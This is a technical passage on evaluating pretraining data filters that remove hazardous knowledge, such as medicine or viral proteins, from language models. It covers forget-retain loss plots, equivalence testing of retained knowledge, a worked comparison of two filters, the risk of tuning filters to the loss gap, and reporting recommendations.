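A developer usually has several candidate filters and can make each one stricter or looser by moving its threshold, the score above which it removes a document or token. To choose between them, the developer has to weigh each filter's loss gap on hazardous text against how much worse the filter makes the model on other subjects. The filter with the largest gap may not be the best, because removing most of the training data would also produce a large gap.

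### The forget-retain plot

Researchers usually compare filters by plotting each filtered model as a point, with its loss on the forget domain on the vertical axis and its loss on the retain domain on the horizontal axis. Good filters are near the top left, where the model predicts the unwanted subject badly and everything else well. One filter is better than another if its model has a higher forget loss at the same retain loss.

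If one filter gives a higher loss than another on both axes, it may simply be stricter. To find out, the developer can train models at several thresholds for each filter, which turns each filter's point into a curve. A filter whose curve lies above the other's everywhere is better at any level of strictness.

Rathi and Radford drew such curves for token and document filtering. They trained 521-million-parameter models on data after the filters had removed 3% to 50% of the tokens, and plotted medical loss against biology loss. At equal medical loss, the token-filtered models consistently had lower biology loss. This makes sense because a document filter also discards the harmless parts of each medical document.

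The comparison may favour token filtering somewhat, because loss masking acts directly on the loss, and the token classifier and the test used the same labels. But token filtering also damaged medical answers more in larger models, so the ranking was probably right.

The best threshold may depend on model size. In another experiment, Rathi and Radford applied loss masking at several thresholds to models of up to 521 million parameters. Stricter filters raised the retain loss, but they also brought large enough models closer to the top left of the plot. Rathi and Radford argue that a strict filter removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some of the harmless text, which is enough for a large model to learn the harmless subjects. A threshold chosen on small models could therefore be too loose for a large one.

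A simpler comparison holds the amount of removed text constant. Rathi and Radford set each of their token classifiers to remove 20% of the tokens, and the more accurate classifiers generally gave better trade-offs between medical and non-medical loss. Chen and colleagues found the opposite, probably because their test documents were synthetic, while Rathi and Radford's labelled examples included pages from the corpus they were filtering.

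Shilov and colleagues compared models at equal retain loss without extra training runs by plotting each model at regular intervals during training, so that each run became a line. In their experiment with English and Spanish stories, selective gradient masking ended with a slightly higher English loss than a filter that caught 99% of the Spanish. The filtered model had reached about the same English loss after 80% of its training, when its Spanish loss was lower than the masked model's. The masked model's higher Spanish loss was therefore not just a result of being a worse model overall.

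### Changing an axis can change the winner

In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the strict filter gave a better trade-off than the weak one when plotted against general knowledge. The weak filter did better when plotted against knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment, because the strict filter had removed the articles on those subjects. A developer should therefore make a separate plot for each subject worth keeping. Chen and colleagues compared their filters on harmless chemistry and biology questions because overly strict filtering did the most damage there.

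The vertical axis matters as much. Maiwald and colleagues compared nested filters in their 650-million-parameter protein models:

| Proteins removed | Share of training data | Rise in viral loss (nats) | Change in viral contact score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses that infect humans | 0.11% | 0.102 | -0.41 |
| All viruses | 0.88% | 0.125 | -1.70 |
| All viruses and similar proteins | 4.77% | 0.161 | -3.60 |

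The narrowest filter has nearly two thirds of the broadest filter's effect on loss, but only about a ninth of its effect on contact prediction. That ninth is a change of 0.41 points, which is small enough to be chance, since the same filters changed the score on non-viral proteins by between -0.57 and +0.73. One likely reason the two measures differ is that retroviruses dominate the average loss and all three filters remove them.

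A biosecurity expert would want to know how much each filter raises loss on the pathogens of concern, and the averages don't show this either. Excluding influenza A, the broadest filter raised loss on these pathogens by only 0.015 nats more than the narrowest, although it removed 42 times as many proteins.

### Showing that retained knowledge is intact

Chen and colleagues report that their chosen filter caused "no significant drop" on any harmless test, but the tests could have missed a real drop. If a harmless test had the same uncertainty as their hazardous one, ±0.4 percentage points for each model, the difference between the twins' scores would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. A real drop of 1 point, about a third of the 2.9 points by which the filter lowered the hazardous score, would then go undetected more often than not.

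*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals, makes the general point that with a small enough evaluation nothing is detectable. It recommends an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the models differ by an amount that matters and requires evidence against it. The researcher first declares a margin $m$, the smallest difference worth caring about. If $\Delta$ is the true difference in retain loss, the two hypotheses are

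$$H_0: |\Delta| \ge m \qquad\qquad H_1: |\Delta| < m$$

The standard procedure, called two one-sided tests, checks separately that the difference is below $m$ and above $-m$. With the usual 5% level for each test, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between $-m$ and $m$:

$$-m < \hat\Delta - 1.645\,\text{SE} \quad\text{and}\quad \hat\Delta + 1.645\,\text{SE} < m$$

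Here $\hat\Delta$ is the measured difference and SE its standard error. Suppose a filtered model's retain loss is 0.008 nats higher than its twin's and the margin is 0.02. With a standard error of 0.01, the interval runs from -0.008 to 0.024. The difference is not significant, but the result doesn't show that the models are equivalent, because the interval extends past the margin. With a standard error of 0.002, the interval runs from 0.005 to 0.011, so the difference is clearly real but too small to matter under the declared margin.

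Maiwald and colleagues ran this test on 3,000 non-viral proteins with a margin of 0.02 nats. Filtering changed the loss by at most 0.008 nats, well inside the margin, with p-values below $3 \times 10^{-12}$.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, gives the smallest margin that the data support instead of choosing one. For loss, that margin is $|\hat\Delta| + 1.645\,\text{SE}$. The protein study's p-values imply a standard error of at most about 0.0017 nats for the largest change, so its data would have supported a margin of about 0.011 nats.

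Whether 0.02 nats is small depends on the model. The original ESM-2 model with 650 million parameters trained for longer than the study's unfiltered version, and its loss on the non-viral test proteins was 0.076 nats lower. A margin of 0.02 nats is about a quarter of that improvement, though the original may have trained on some of the test proteins, which would exaggerate its advantage. For a text model with a loss of 2.5 nats and a scaling exponent of 0.05, a rise of 0.02 nats is equivalent to losing about 15% of the training compute, which many developers would not call negligible.

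The margin therefore needs a justification. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justifies its margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality partly by comparing it with the spread of the scores, and also reports results at 5 and 7 points. The researcher should also fix the margin before seeing the results, because an ordinary equivalence test loses its guarantee if someone widens the margin until the model passes. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops methods for margins that depend on the data. It also covers the one-sided version of the test, called non-inferiority, which is often enough for a filter because it isn't a problem if the filtered model predicts harmless text better than its twin.

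An equivalence test can still fail to account for chance differences between training runs. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared language models that differ in how they route tokens between specialised sub-networks. Five of ten pairs of models passed as equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten passed at 0.03. But two runs of the same design with different random seeds had losses 0.013 apart. With variation that large, a single pair of models could pass or fail a 0.02 margin by chance. The protein study has the same weakness because it ran each model only once.

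### A decision between two filters

The following figures are invented. A developer using medicine as a stand-in has two filters, each set to remove 10% of the tokens. Filter A mostly removes text that reads like a biomedical paper. Filter B looks for diseases and treatments in any kind of writing. The developer trains a 500-million-parameter model with each filter and a third of the same size on unfiltered data. All three are then tested on medical papers and on plant-science papers from the same publisher.

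| Loss gap (nats) | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Medical papers | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Plant-science papers | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Difference | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Filter A has the larger raw gap, but most of it also appears on the matched papers, which contain no medicine. After subtracting each filter's gap on those papers, filter B's remaining gap is 0.12 nats larger than filter A's. If each gap has an independent standard error of 0.01, this difference has a standard error of 0.02, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

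The gap on plant science counts against filter A whether the model is merely unfamiliar with scientific prose or the filter has damaged its knowledge of plant science, which the developer wanted to keep. In the second case, subtracting the gap may also understate how much medical knowledge the model lost, so the developer can't yet be sure which filter removed more of it.

Ranking the two filters doesn't strictly require the twin, because its loss cancels when one gap is subtracted from the other. The twin is still needed to tell whether either filter had much effect.

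The next step is to train larger models, big enough that the unfiltered one can answer medical questions. This is expensive, so it makes sense only for the last few candidates. Suppose the results at 7 billion parameters are:

| Test | Unfiltered | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 medical exam questions (guessing scores 25%) | 55% | 46% | 31% |
| 500 free answers to medical questions, share correct | 40% | 29% | 9% |
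| 1,000 plant-science exam questions | 58% | 50% | 57% |

The developer should choose filter B. It removed 80% of the model's advantage over guessing on the medical exam, compared with 30% for filter A, and the free-response answers show the same pattern. Filter A also lowered the model's plant science score by 8 points, so part of its loss gap on those papers came from missing knowledge.

If filter A had done better on the medical tests, the answers should have counted for more than the adjusted gap, because they are closer to what a user would get from the model. The choice is hardest when the answers don't show a difference between the filters, as with the four filters in *Deep Ignorance*. The adjusted gap is then the best evidence available, and the damage to retained subjects may determine which filter to choose.

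### What happens when a filter is tuned to the loss gap

A developer might get a filter like Filter A by trying hundreds of settings and keeping whichever gives the largest gap on medical papers. Removing the whole genre of academic papers is an easy way to increase that gap. Papers on crop yields contain no medicine, but if thousands of them are removed, the model trains on fewer abstracts, citations and statistics, so its loss on medical papers rises. A forum page where patients describe their treatment in everyday words may stay in the data, because removing it hardly changes the loss on journal articles. The model may therefore have as much medical knowledge as before, even though the gap has grown.

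Shilov and colleagues worried that a few tokens with extremely high losses might account for their gradient-masked model's high biology loss. They plotted the losses of all the tokens and instead found a broad shift towards moderately higher values. This check can detect a few outliers, but it can't rule out an unfamiliar genre as the cause, because that could produce much the same shift.

Forget loss is even harder to use for judging methods that raise it directly. When Glarou and Jaggi varied the strength of their suppression method, they compared the loss on retained text with the amount of further medical training a model needed to match an otherwise identical unfiltered model. This trade-off improved in larger models. The amount of further training needed is harder to inflate than the initial forget loss, but it tests durability and takes much more work to measure.

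Comparing more filters also gives luck more influence over which one looks best. If ten filters are equally good and each gap has a standard error of 0.006 nats, the one that scores best will look about 0.009 nats better than average. This bias is small next to a gap of 0.3 nats, but it could easily change which of two similar thresholds looks better.

One protection is to choose the threshold by a measure other than loss. Rathi and Radford used, for their main experiments, the threshold that gave their classifier the highest F1 score on held-out web pages, and only then measured the models' loss.

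A developer who tunes on loss needs a second withheld corpus from different sources, and should use it only once, after choosing the filter. If the first corpus consists of journal articles, the second could contain hospital leaflets, textbook chapters and forum posts. If filter A's gap falls from 0.42 nats on the first corpus to 0.12 on the second, while filter B's only falls from 0.30 to 0.27, filter A was probably tuned to journal articles. If the developer then adjusts the filter, the second corpus has become part of the tuning, and the next version needs a third corpus. For hazardous subjects, an outside institute could enforce the single use by keeping the second corpus and testing only the final model.

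The developer also has to train the chosen model again from a different random start, because a new corpus does not correct for luck in training.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a claim that one filter is better than another:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Withheld corpus | Sources, size, how the researchers removed copies and off-topic text, and whether the filter helped choose it |
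| Unfiltered twin | Its loss on every test text, and what replaced the removed data |
| Matched control | The gap on harmless text of the same genre |
| Subtopics | The gap and number of documents for each, as far as is safe to publish |
| Uncertainty | Standard errors, the number of training runs, and the margin for any claim of equivalence |
| Unit conversion | The compute-equivalent figure and the range of unfiltered models behind it |
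| Answers | At least one test of questions or free answers, in a model large enough to do well without the filter |
| Tuning | How many filters and thresholds the developer tried, and on which texts |

The last item is easy to leave out, and without it a reader can't tell a filter that worked from the luckiest of fifty.

The Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues covers several of these items. They averaged results over three training runs and tested only on encyclopedia articles, so genre was well matched. But they did not include an answer-based test.

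### Why there is no pass mark

Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet relates a change in loss to biological risk for models like theirs, so there is no basis yet for a rule such as "a filter passes if the gap is at least 0.3 nats". They used 0.02 nats as the margin for treating changes on non-viral proteins as negligible and as the cut-off for counting a viral family as degraded, not as a risk threshold.

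A pass mark for the gap would also be flawed, because the risk depends on what a model can do, and the gap measures only how much worse it is than its unfiltered twin. A pass mark of 0.1 nats would fail the smallest protein model (gap 0.006) and pass the largest (gap 0.173), even though the largest still predicts viral proteins better than the smallest after filtering.

A threshold for the loss itself would make more sense. For example, a developer could require the filtered model to predict hazardous text no better than an unfiltered model that experts have tested and judged harmless. The two models might still differ in what they know, since models with equal losses on articles can answer questions very differently. The threshold would also be only as reliable as the experts' judgement of the unfiltered model, which they would have to base on what it can help people do.
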